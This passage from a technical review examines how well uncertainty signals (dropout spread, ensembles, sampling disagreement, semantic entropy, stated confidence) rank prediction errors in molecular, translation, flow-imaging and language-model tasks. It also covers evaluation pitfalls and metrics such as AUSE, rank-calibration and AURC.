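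Yin and colleagues tested whether the spread grows as molecules become less similar to the training set. They drew molecules from a large public database and correlated the spread with dissimilarity. For redox potential, the correlations for dropout were 0.33 and 0.35 with the two networks. For solubility they were −0.22 and −0.09, so the spread tended to be smaller for less familiar molecules. The average distance to the three nearest training molecules had a correlation of 0.97 with dissimilarity for solubility, but a high value was almost guaranteed because both quantities measure similarity. On the ordinary test set, the same distance had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the errors.

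The researchers also removed one group of molecules at a time from the training data and checked whether the spread for that group rose along with its error. Across the 15 groups, dropout's rank correlation ranged from 0.81 (redox potential, descriptors) to −0.46 (redox potential, graph). With so few groups, only the 0.81 is clearly different from zero.

Yin and colleagues gained little by using dropout spread to choose new training molecules for the descriptor network. Compared with random choice, it reduced the error by an extra 0.13% for solubility and 0.01% for redox potential. They ran only one round of selection, though, and the gain might build up over several.

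### Scoring translations

The neural network COMET takes a source sentence, a machine translation and a human translation, and predicts the score a person would give the machine translation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) ran COMET 100 times per translation with a dropout rate of 0.1 and compared the result with an ensemble of five networks. They correlated the standard deviation of the predicted scores with the absolute difference between predicted and human scores, using Pearson's coefficient rather than Spearman's, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for molecules.

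The main test covered nine language pairs, with an average of 1,391 source segments per pair and up to 16 systems translating each. Dropout's coefficient ranged from 0.02 for English to Tamil to 0.28 for English to German. It was higher than the ensemble's on five pairs and lower on four. The ensemble had the higher average, 0.21 compared with 0.16, almost entirely because of English to Chinese, where its coefficient was 0.48 and dropout's was 0.06. Both averaged 0.17 over the other eight pairs.

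Noise in the human scores lowers these coefficients. Glushkova and colleagues repeated the test on two language pairs with more careful scores, based on annotators' marking of individual errors as minor or major. Dropout's coefficient rose from 0.11 to 0.31 for Chinese to English and from 0.28 to 0.41 for English to German. On four pairs where the target was how much editing a translation needed, a less subjective measure, dropout's coefficient ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. The ensemble's coefficient was higher on all four pairs, by at most 0.05.

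A high coefficient is hard to reach because the size of each error depends partly on chance, even when the uncertainties are perfectly calibrated. Glushkova and colleagues instead say that a model with a high coefficient could correct its own predictions, which is not quite right, since an error can't be corrected from its size alone without knowing its direction. With normal errors, a perfectly calibrated signal would get a Pearson coefficient of 0.28 if its standard deviations varied by about 23% of their mean, and 0.48 if they varied by about 45%. Coefficients of this size could therefore come from a good signal whose uncertainties vary little or a mediocre one whose uncertainties vary a lot.

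For English to German, going from 25 passes to 200 raised the coefficient only from 0.200 to 0.210, so too few passes were not the problem. Dropout placement mattered more. Dropout in the last layers alone was ineffective, so Glushkova and colleagues switched it on throughout the network.

In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues took networks they had tuned on news and tested them on transcripts of talks. The average dropout variance fell in all three language pairs, although it should have risen on unfamiliar text. Within the English to German talks, the variance still tracked error no worse than it did on news, with a correlation of 0.18 against 0.13. But a user who mixed talks with news would tend to trust the talks more, because their variance was lower.

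### Flow velocities from particle images

Particle image velocimetry measures a flow by photographing small particles in it twice and working out how far they moved. In *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran one network on each image pair at four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) instead of using dropout. They then rotated the four velocity fields back and measured their spread. The rotations are fixed, so the passes are not random. Wang and Hu's team also tested four separately trained networks, and a second network that learned to predict the uncertainty from the images and the estimated velocities. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between each method's uncertainty and the size of the error.

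| Images | Four rotations | Four networks | Uncertainty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Test images with strong added noise | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Unfamiliar scene, alley | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar scene, bamboo | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Unfamiliar rotating flow | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The uncertainty network reached a coefficient of 0.73 on familiar images, so the rotations missed much of the pattern in the errors. The rotations degraded less than the network on unfamiliar images, where the network also lost its calibration. Its 95% intervals contained only 5%, 12% and 26% of the true velocities on the three unfamiliar examples, compared with 49% to 84% for the rotations.

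These coefficients are higher than those for molecules, but each image supplies tens of thousands of neighbouring velocities that resemble one another, and the results for unfamiliar inputs come from single examples. Having both easy and difficult regions in an image probably also widens the range of errors, which raises the coefficient. Wang and colleagues also tested blurred images, but those results are hard to use because they report 0.82 for the four networks on images with no blur, while the noise experiment gives 0.49 for what should be the same images.

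### Accuracy of the ranking and its computing cost

Dropout saves time in training but takes extra time at prediction. Zerva and colleagues compared five uncertainty signals for translation scores, using networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.15. The table gives Pearson's coefficients, averaged over 16 language pairs for ordinary ratings and over three for the more careful, error-based scores.

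| Signal | Networks trained | Passes per translation | Ordinary ratings | Error-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Learned noise | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Learned noise plus dropout | 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Second network that predicts the error | 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Learned noise beat dropout with about a hundredth of the compute per translation. On the ordinary ratings, much of its lead again comes from English to Chinese, where learned noise scored 0.73 and dropout 0.08. Without that pair, the plain averages are about 0.13 for learned noise and 0.11 for dropout. The advantage of combining the two methods is more convincing, because the combination beat dropout alone on all 16 pairs. On the error-based scores, however, it adds nothing noticeable to learned noise alone, so the 99 extra passes seem unnecessary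 there.

Learned noise can rank errors even for computed redox potentials, which contain no measurement noise, because it also absorbs the network's systematic errors. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* reports the same effect for computed molecular energies, using ensembles of ten networks that each predict their own noise. When the networks trained only on the most accurate energies, their disagreement was the weakest signal for ranking errors on every test set. After pretraining on energies that were less accurate but took less computation, disagreement ranked errors at least as well as learned noise on three of four test sets.

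Learned noise depends on the test data resembling the training data. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ensembles, again without dropout, in networks that predict the forces between atoms. Learned noise was effective only for atomic arrangements like those in training, and ensembles were better for other arrangements. In one test, the networks were trained on 78 low-energy arrangements of ammonia and tested on 200 that reached much higher energies.

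The translation study contains a similar case that does include dropout. The error-based results in the table come from networks that Zerva and colleagues had tuned on earlier error-based scores. Without that tuning, learned noise got 0.09, 0.08 and 0.13 on the three language pairs, and dropout got 0.13, 0.12 and 0.14. If the network can be retrained on the right kind of data, learned noise is therefore worth trying before running 100 dropout passes. For a finished network that has to work on a new kind of score or input, dropout is still a reasonable but weak fallback.

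## Repeated sampling from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each forward pass turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

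Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, list four places where randomness can enter: the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the drawing of tokens. Repeated sampling leaves the weights unchanged, unlike dropout, which disturbs them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bayesian account, in which epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which setting of the weights is right. Samples from one set of weights therefore contain no information about this uncertainty. They show how one trained model divides its probability among answers, which it may do because the question is ambiguous or because it never learned the answer.

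### From variance to disagreement

Text answers have no numerical variance, so people measure how much the samples disagree. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, which is 0.6 here. The other common measure is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. Here the groups contain six, three and one answers, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. Treating the two wordings of "Canberra" as different answers would give 1.28, and the extra 0.38 would reflect only phrasing.

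A second language model usually forms the groups by checking whether two answers imply each other. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the full definition, which averages −ln P(meaning) over the model's answers and so uses the model's probabilities instead of counts. Other measures average the similarity between pairs of answers without grouping them. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on quiz questions, school mathematics and programming. Two pairwise similarity measures did best overall, but the ranking changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering.

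### Dropout inside a language model

Dropout also works in a language model, but regenerating a long answer under every mask takes a lot of computation. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* avoids this for mathematical questions. The researchers generated one solution with dropout off, then ran the model over that fixed text several times with dropout on. They used mutual information to compare the probabilities that the passes gave to the tokens of the final answer, and defined confidence as 1 minus the mutual information. The entropy of the averaged probabilities levelled off after about five passes.

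The results depended heavily on the dropout rate, which the researchers chose separately for each model and dataset. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 increased this error from 0.16 to 0.51 on GSM8K, a set of school problems, but reduced it from 0.31 to 0.14 on the harder GSMHard. With the chosen rates, dropout had the lowest calibration error of six methods for all five models on GSMHard, but for only one of the ten combinations of model and dataset on the two easier datasets.

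This doesn't show that dropout ranked the errors. A higher dropout rate lowers confidence in general, which helps on a dataset where most answers are wrong. Llama-3.1-8B got 35% of the GSMHard test problems right. Stating a confidence of 35% every time would give a mean squared error of about 0.23, and dropout at its best rate also got 0.23 on the 100 tuning examples. The fixed text is another limitation, because every pass takes the same solution as input and a wrong step in it leads to an error that all the passes share.

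### How well disagreement orders errors

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of samples affects uncertainty estimates in three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They generated ten answers to each question in 17 tasks, repeatedly drew 2, 5 or 8 of them, and tested how well agreement among the drawn answers separated right majority answers from wrong ones. They also asked the models to state a confidence with each answer. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

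| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Agreement becomes a steadily better predictor of correctness with more samples, partly because two samples can only agree or differ. An AUROC of 0.71 from this yes-or-no signal means disagreement was 41 percentage points more common on wrong answers than on right ones. But two samples combined with stated confidence did better than eight samples of either signal alone, and each sample from a reasoning model takes a lot of compute. Agreement was weaker than average in some cases, such as Qwen3-30B on GSM8K, where its AUROC was only 0.57 with two samples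 and 0.60 with eight.

Spearman coefficients are rarer in this literature. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an audit by Ding with 50 samples per question, in which the coefficient between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The upper end of this range is fairly strong, because the coefficient must stay below 0.87 when answers are scored only as right or wrong. However, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where its agreement exceeded 0.8. The 48% is a rough figure because the data came from students' separate runs with no record of the exact model version.

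Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a similar result in two small models with 64 samples per question. Among the GPQA Diamond questions with the highest agreement, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B's only 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna also measured how strongly the model preferred its chosen option to the next best one. Over the whole test set, strong preferences were about 6 percentage points more common among correct samples than incorrect ones, but there was no clear difference between correct and incorrect samples of the same question. A signal like this can help a little in choosing which questions to check, but not in choosing between answers to the same question.

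Guessing also limits what any signal can achieve on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c. Even if a signal ranks every known answer above every guess, the lucky guesses only tie with the wrong ones, so Althoubi derives a highest possible AUROC of

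K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond. With four options, K is 0.18 and the limit is about 0.73. The observed 0.605 for agreement is still weak, but it should be compared with 0.73, not 1.

#### An audit with very few errors

In a September 2026 audit, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues gave two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the same 100 questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. They then sampled three more answers to each question from each model. The share of these that matched the original answer had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. The confidence the models stated with their answers did much better, at 0.956 and 0.937.

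All three further samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Because there were so few errors, the 95% confidence intervals for these shares are wide, from 14% to 79% for DeepSeek and from 3% to 65% for Sonnet. The audit shows that unanimous errors occur in current models, but not how common they are.

It also shows how much the result can depend on the labels. Automatic matching had marked 14 DeepSeek answers and 12 Sonnet answers as wrong. Meyer and colleagues read them and found that four of the DeepSeek answers and three of the Sonnet answers were right. They also dropped one disputed question for both models. A correct answer labeled as wrong looks like a confident mistake, so about a third of the apparent errors could have distorted the result.

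### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples and the temperature-zero answer all have the same wrong meaning. They tested four models on quiz and science questions, with separate test sets for self-consistent errors and all other errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

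The failure follows almost directly from the definition. If all samples agree, their entropy is at or near its minimum, so a self-consistent wrong answer can at best tie with a right one. Self-consistent errors are also harder, though still possible, to detect with methods that don't use agreement. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize errors from a model's internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.79 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.92 on other errors.

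Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of all errors. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer with size on the science questions, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this trend continues, disagreement between samples will miss a larger fraction of the remaining errors.

#### The effect of reasoning

Althoubi showed that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, using Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. For each question with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, he computed the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "7" and "40", this probability is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3.

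The probability was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model size and dataset. On 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. Reasoning also makes errors rarer, so the errors with and without reasoning fall on different questions. But the increase remained in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to questions with at least two wrong answers in each condition.

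Reasoning made agreement slightly worse at identifying errors, but the paper's title suggests a more serious failure than the measurements show. On the competition problems, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 without reasoning to 0.92 with it for the smaller model, and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger. On the other four datasets, it fell by about 0.06 for both models. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell, from 37% to 14%, so a user of the reasoning model has far fewer errors to find.

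#### A fixed preference for the wrong answer

More samples would help if the agreement on a wrong answer were an accident of a particular batch. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this with several batches of answers to each question:

1. Set one batch aside. From the others, estimate how often the model answers the question correctly and how its wrong answers are distributed.
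2. Simulate batches of independent answers with these probabilities.
3. Keep the batches in which the most common answer is wrong, and compare their agreement with that of the real batches.

For five open models, with four batches of 32 answers per question, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. Each model behaved as if it had a fixed tendency to give a particular wrong answer on each question, and each sample were drawn independently. If so, more samples would give a more precise estimate of that tendency but couldn't show that the answer is wrong.

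For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Preferences that shift from batch to batch could explain the rest. However, the GPT-4.1 answers were collected with a different procedure, so the gap may have nothing to do with the model.

### What a second model adds

A different model may not share the preference. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the other 90%, at least some of the second model's answers would differ, which could serve as a warning. The usefulness of this warning also depends on how often the second model disagrees with correct answers, which the 9.6% figure doesn't measure.

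Different models are still far from independent. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't contradict the 9.6%.

Tan and colleagues used the second model less directly. They gave it the first model's answer and used a probe on its internal activations to estimate whether the answer was wrong. On self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the Qwen probe, so most of the gain came from using a larger model. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, neither probe exceeded 0.825 alone, but together they reached 0.845. The two models' activations therefore contain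 different information, though the gain is small and the probes need labelled training examples.

### Answer length as a common cause

Even a strong correlation between uncertainty and error can come from how researchers score the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that answer length can affect both the uncertainty estimate and the measured error.

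Many uncertainty measures use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. The longer answer looks more uncertain even though the model was equally sure of every token. Semantic entropy can have the same problem when it uses these probabilities instead of counts of sampled answers.

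Many evaluations judge an answer's correctness by its word overlap with a reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, is 0.29. Several papers count anything below 0.5 as wrong, which would include this correct answer. Long answers then tend to have both high uncertainty and a "wrong" label, so uncertainty correlates with measured error even if it contains no information about real mistakes.

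Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures under seven ways of scoring correctness, using four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty measure under word-overlap scores, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. Of the scoring methods, the language model judges agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers.

#### Removing the effect of length

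A partial rank correlation tests whether uncertainty and error are still related after controlling for length. It uses the Spearman coefficients between uncertainty and error (r_ue), uncertainty and length (r_ul), and error and length (r_el).

partial coefficient = (r_ue − r_ul × r_el) / √[(1 − r_ul²)(1 − r_el²)]

Suppose r_ue is 0.40. If r_ul is 0.70 and r_el is 0.50, the partial coefficient is 0.05/0.62 = 0.08, so length accounts for nearly all of the relationship. If r_ul is 0.30 and r_el is 0.20, the partial coefficient is 0.36, so length accounts for little of it.

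The formula removes only the part of the relationship that is linear in the ranks. Matching by length avoids this limitation. A researcher sorts the answers into groups of similar length, computes the coefficient between uncertainty and error within each group, and averages the results. Length needs to vary little within each group, but each group also needs enough answers to give a usable coefficient.

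Length can be a real sign of error, so a drop in the coefficient does not prove that the scoring was biased. Althoubi scored mathematics answers by exact match, which doesn't penalize length, and length alone still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on the 500 competition problems. Harder problems probably lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes. The test is still useful because it shows whether a signal adds anything to length, which takes no extra computation to measure. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions gave an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi removed the effect of length, because longer solutions simply contained more of these words.

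### Mistakes by automated judges

Replacing word overlap with a better judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because every automated judge makes mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without changing the order of the measures. Suppose 30% of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and 10% of those labelled right are really wrong. Each AUROC's distance from 0.5 is then multiplied by 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.74, and one of 0.60 appears as 0.56.

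The ranking of uncertainty measures can change when the judge's mistakes are related to the uncertainty. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared seven measures on answers from four small models, using human labels and a range of automated judges. They rated the judges good, medium or poor by how well they matched the human labels. The table shows the average rank, under each kind of judge, of the measure that was best according to the human labels. AmbigQA is another set of factual questions, some of them ambiguous.

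| Model and questions | Best measure by human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | Share of samples that don't contradict the answer | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 8B, ambiguous AmbigQA | Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3B, unambiguous AmbigQA | Answer probability, adjusted for length | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

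In the first row, a medium judge would have led researchers to reject the best of the seven disagreement measures. In the last row, even poor judges did no harm. Each row uses only 100 questions, so some of the measures may be too close to rank reliably. But chance differences between questions can't explain changes that come from relabelling the same answers.

Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used automated judges, only 14 checked them against human judgments. A careful evaluation would have people label a few hundred answers and compute the uncertainty measure's AUROC with both the human and the automated labels, because a judge's overall accuracy only roughly predicted its effect on the comparison. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to judge the answers and to supply the uncertainty, since its mistakes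 would then probably affect both.

### Rank-calibration

Rank-calibration is an alternative to AUROC designed for text, where correctness is often a matter of degree. AUROC requires a threshold that divides answers into right and wrong, and the choice of threshold can change which uncertainty measure ranks best. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA with ROUGE-L scores, the probability of the answer was the worst of several uncertainty measures at thresholds below 0.2 and the best at thresholds above 0.8.

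An uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated if average correctness always falls as uncertainty rises. To estimate how far a measure is from this:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into equal groups.
2. Compute the average correctness score in each group.
3. For each group, take the share of the other groups with lower or equal uncertainty, and the share with higher or equal correctness. The two shares should be the same.
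4. Average the absolute differences over all groups. This is the rank-calibration error.

Suppose five groups, from least to most uncertain, have average correctness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The second and third groups are in the wrong order. The two shares differ by 0.25 for each of these groups and are equal for the other three, so the error is (0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.10. If the groups were in random order, the expected error would be 0.40 with five groups and 0.35 with twenty.

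Huang and colleagues used this to compare semantic entropy with answer probability for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, again with ROUGE-L scores. At a temperature of 1, semantic entropy had an error of 0.05 on TriviaQA, 0.21 on SQuAD (questions about a given passage) and 0.07 on Natural Questions (real search queries). Answer probability had a lower error on TriviaQA (0.02) and SQuAD (0.05), but a higher one on Natural Questions (0.21).

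Chance variation in whether individual answers are correct lowers Spearman's coefficient even for a good measure. The rank-calibration error averages correctness within large groups, which removes most of this noise and makes zero a realistic target. But it ignores how much correctness changes between groups. Average correctness scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 across five groups would give an error of zero, although such a measure would be almost useless for deciding which answers to check. Any bias in the correctness score also affects the error. Answer probability and ROUGE-L both depend on length, so some of answer probability's low errors may come from length rather than from information about mistakes. Plotting each group's average correctness would show how much it changes between groups, and repeating the calculation among answers of similar length would test for the effect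 of length.

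## Other checks to report beside the coefficient

Spearman's coefficient doesn't show how much error a user avoids by setting aside the uncertain predictions, or whether the uncertainties are the right size. It also doesn't distinguish a confident mistake from a false alarm. Several curves provide this missing information, and some researchers would use them instead of the coefficient.

### Sparsification curves

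A sparsification curve shows the mean error of the remaining predictions as someone removes those with the largest spread, one by one. If the spread is useful, the curve falls. A second curve shows what happens when the predictions with the largest actual errors go first. This is the curve of a perfect error predictor, often called the oracle, and no signal can do better. The area between the two curves is the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). It comes from a 2018 paper on optical flow by Ilg and colleagues, who described it only in words. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, supplied a formula. For a test set of n predictions it amounts to:

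AUSE = (1/n) × Σ [u(i) − o(i)] / u(n), summed over i from 1 to n

Here u(i) is the mean absolute error of the i predictions with the smallest spreads, o(i) is the mean of the i smallest absolute errors, and u(n) is the mean absolute error of the whole set. The measure is zero when sorting the predictions by spread also sorts them by absolute error.

The two invented sets of eight predictions with a coefficient of 0.33, one containing a confident mistake and the other a false alarm, show what AUSE adds. If the errors are 1 to 8 months, the mean errors of the remaining predictions are:

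| Predictions left | Confident mistake | False alarm | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

AUSE is 0.38 for the set with the confident mistake and 0.19 for the set with the false alarm. Removing predictions in random order would give 0.39 on average, so by this measure the spread in the first set is barely more useful than a random ordering.

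AUSE also depends on how large the errors are. If the confident mistake were 40 months instead of 8, Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.33, but AUSE would rise to 1.42, far worse than the 0.62 for a random order. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* notes that AUSE penalizes misplacing large errors more heavily. Some papers use root mean squared error instead of mean absolute error, which gives outliers even more weight, as *ImmuVis* (2026) points out. A report should therefore state which error measure it used and give the random-order value, since that value changes with the errors.

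A sparsification curve also makes it easy to compare the spread with a signal that requires no extra computation, such as the predicted value. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, predicted daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada with an ensemble of ten networks. AUSE was 0.071, which is close to perfect. When they removed the 10% of predictions with the largest spread, the root mean squared error of the rest fell to 29% of its original value. Removing the 10% with the highest predicted flow reduced it to 35%, and removing the 10% with the largest actual errors would have reduced it to 14%. Most of the ranking therefore reflects larger errors when rivers are high, which a forecaster can see from the prediction itself.

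### A simulated curve instead of a perfect predictor

A standard deviation cannot predict individual errors, so Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, recommends replacing the perfect predictor's curve with the one that calibrated uncertainties would give. "Confidence curve" is another name for a sparsification curve. The new reference curve comes from the same simulation as the reference coefficient, except that each round of random errors produces a sparsification curve instead of a coefficient. The reference curve is the average over about 500 rounds, and the middle 95% of the simulated curves form a band around it.

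Unlike the reference coefficient, the curve can also test the overall size of the uncertainties. For this, Pernot uses the root mean squared error without dividing it by its value for the whole set. If all the uncertainties double, the reference curve doubles in height, but the real curve does not change because the order of the uncertainties is the same. With the root mean squared error, the reference curve is also the same for any error distribution with the stated standard deviations, and the distribution affects only the width of the band.

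One of Pernot's examples is a random forest that predicts how impurities diffuse through materials, with 2,040 test cases. The real curve lay below the reference, so the uncertainties were too large. The distance between the curves, summed over 100 points, was 9.5, whereas with calibrated uncertainties it would stay below 1.1 in 95% of simulations. Dividing every uncertainty by √2 reduced the distance to 0.77, within the new limit of 0.83. Neither Spearman's coefficient nor AUSE could have shown the problem or the improvement, because the division didn't change the order of the uncertainties.

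The opposite failure also occurs. Pernot found that the uncertainties for 257 predicted heats of formation were about the right size on average, but the curve did not fall at all as the most uncertain predictions were removed. Those uncertainties could not help anyone choose which predictions to check.

### Error-based calibration

Error-based calibration tests whether the uncertainties match the typical size of the errors at each level of uncertainty, not just on average. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) describes the usual plot, which groups predictions into bins by uncertainty and shows each bin's root mean squared error against its root mean variance (the square root of the average squared uncertainty). If the uncertainties are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

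The bins are necessary because an average over the whole test set ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error. In a simulation, Pernot randomly shuffled correct uncertainties among 5,000 predictions. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the average squared uncertainty, as good a match as before, but the binned plot showed that the errors and uncertainties were unrelated. Pernot used 15 bins of about 333 predictions each. Wider bins hide local problems, and narrower ones are noisier, so the points need confidence intervals, for example from a bootstrap.

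With few dropout passes, the lowest-spread bin also includes inputs whose spread came out small by chance. Their errors then look too large for their spread, even if the method is sound.

The river forecasts show that the spread can rank errors well and still be far too small. Gallant and Wilson divided the predictions into ten groups by predicted flow and compared the standard deviation of the errors with the spread, corrected for the ensemble's ten members. The standard deviation was 2.1 times the corrected spread in the lowest group and 4.3 times in the highest. Multiplying every spread by one factor cannot fix this, because the errors grew about 2.5 times when the spread doubled. On the 603 days when the observed flow exceeded everything in the training record, the ratio was 18. That figure is less certain, since gauges measure extreme flows poorly and choosing days by their observed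 flow can bias the comparison. Part of the mismatch also comes from noise and from errors the ensemble members share, which the spread cannot include. Catchments where the spread ranked errors better tended to have a slightly worse match between the size of the spread and the size of the errors.

Gallant and Wilson's groups also illustrate Pernot's distinction between consistency, which is calibration at each level of uncertainty, and adaptivity, which is calibration across different kinds of input. A dropout network could be consistent without being adaptive. Its spread might be too small for toddlers' X-rays and too large for teenagers', with the two errors cancelling within every bin when the X-rays are binned by spread. Binning them by age would reveal the errors.

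### Risk-coverage curves for classification

In classification, the counterpart of the sparsification curve is the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of predictions that the system does not reject, and selective risk as the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risk over all levels of coverage:

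AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

where R_i is the error rate among the i most confident predictions. Keerthana and Hussain's summary measure for their patient records was of this kind.

Suppose again that two of ten predictions are wrong, with spread ranks 8 and 10. As predictions are added from lowest spread to highest, the error rate stays at 0 through the seventh, then becomes 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. AURC is the mean of these ten rates, 0.044. The best possible order, with the errors at ranks 9 and 10, gives 0.031, and a random order gives 0.2 on average. The best and random values depend on the overall error rate, so *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) both rescale AURC relative to them. On the second paper's scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is random, and the example scores (0.044 − 0.031)/(0.2 − 0.031) = 0.07.

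AURC penalizes confident mistakes far more than Spearman's coefficient or AUROC does. With ten predictions, a wrong answer ranked most confident raises the error rate at every level of coverage and adds 0.29 to the area, while one ranked least confident adds only 0.01. But the left end of the curve is computed from very few predictions, so one or two mistakes there can change the area noticeably.

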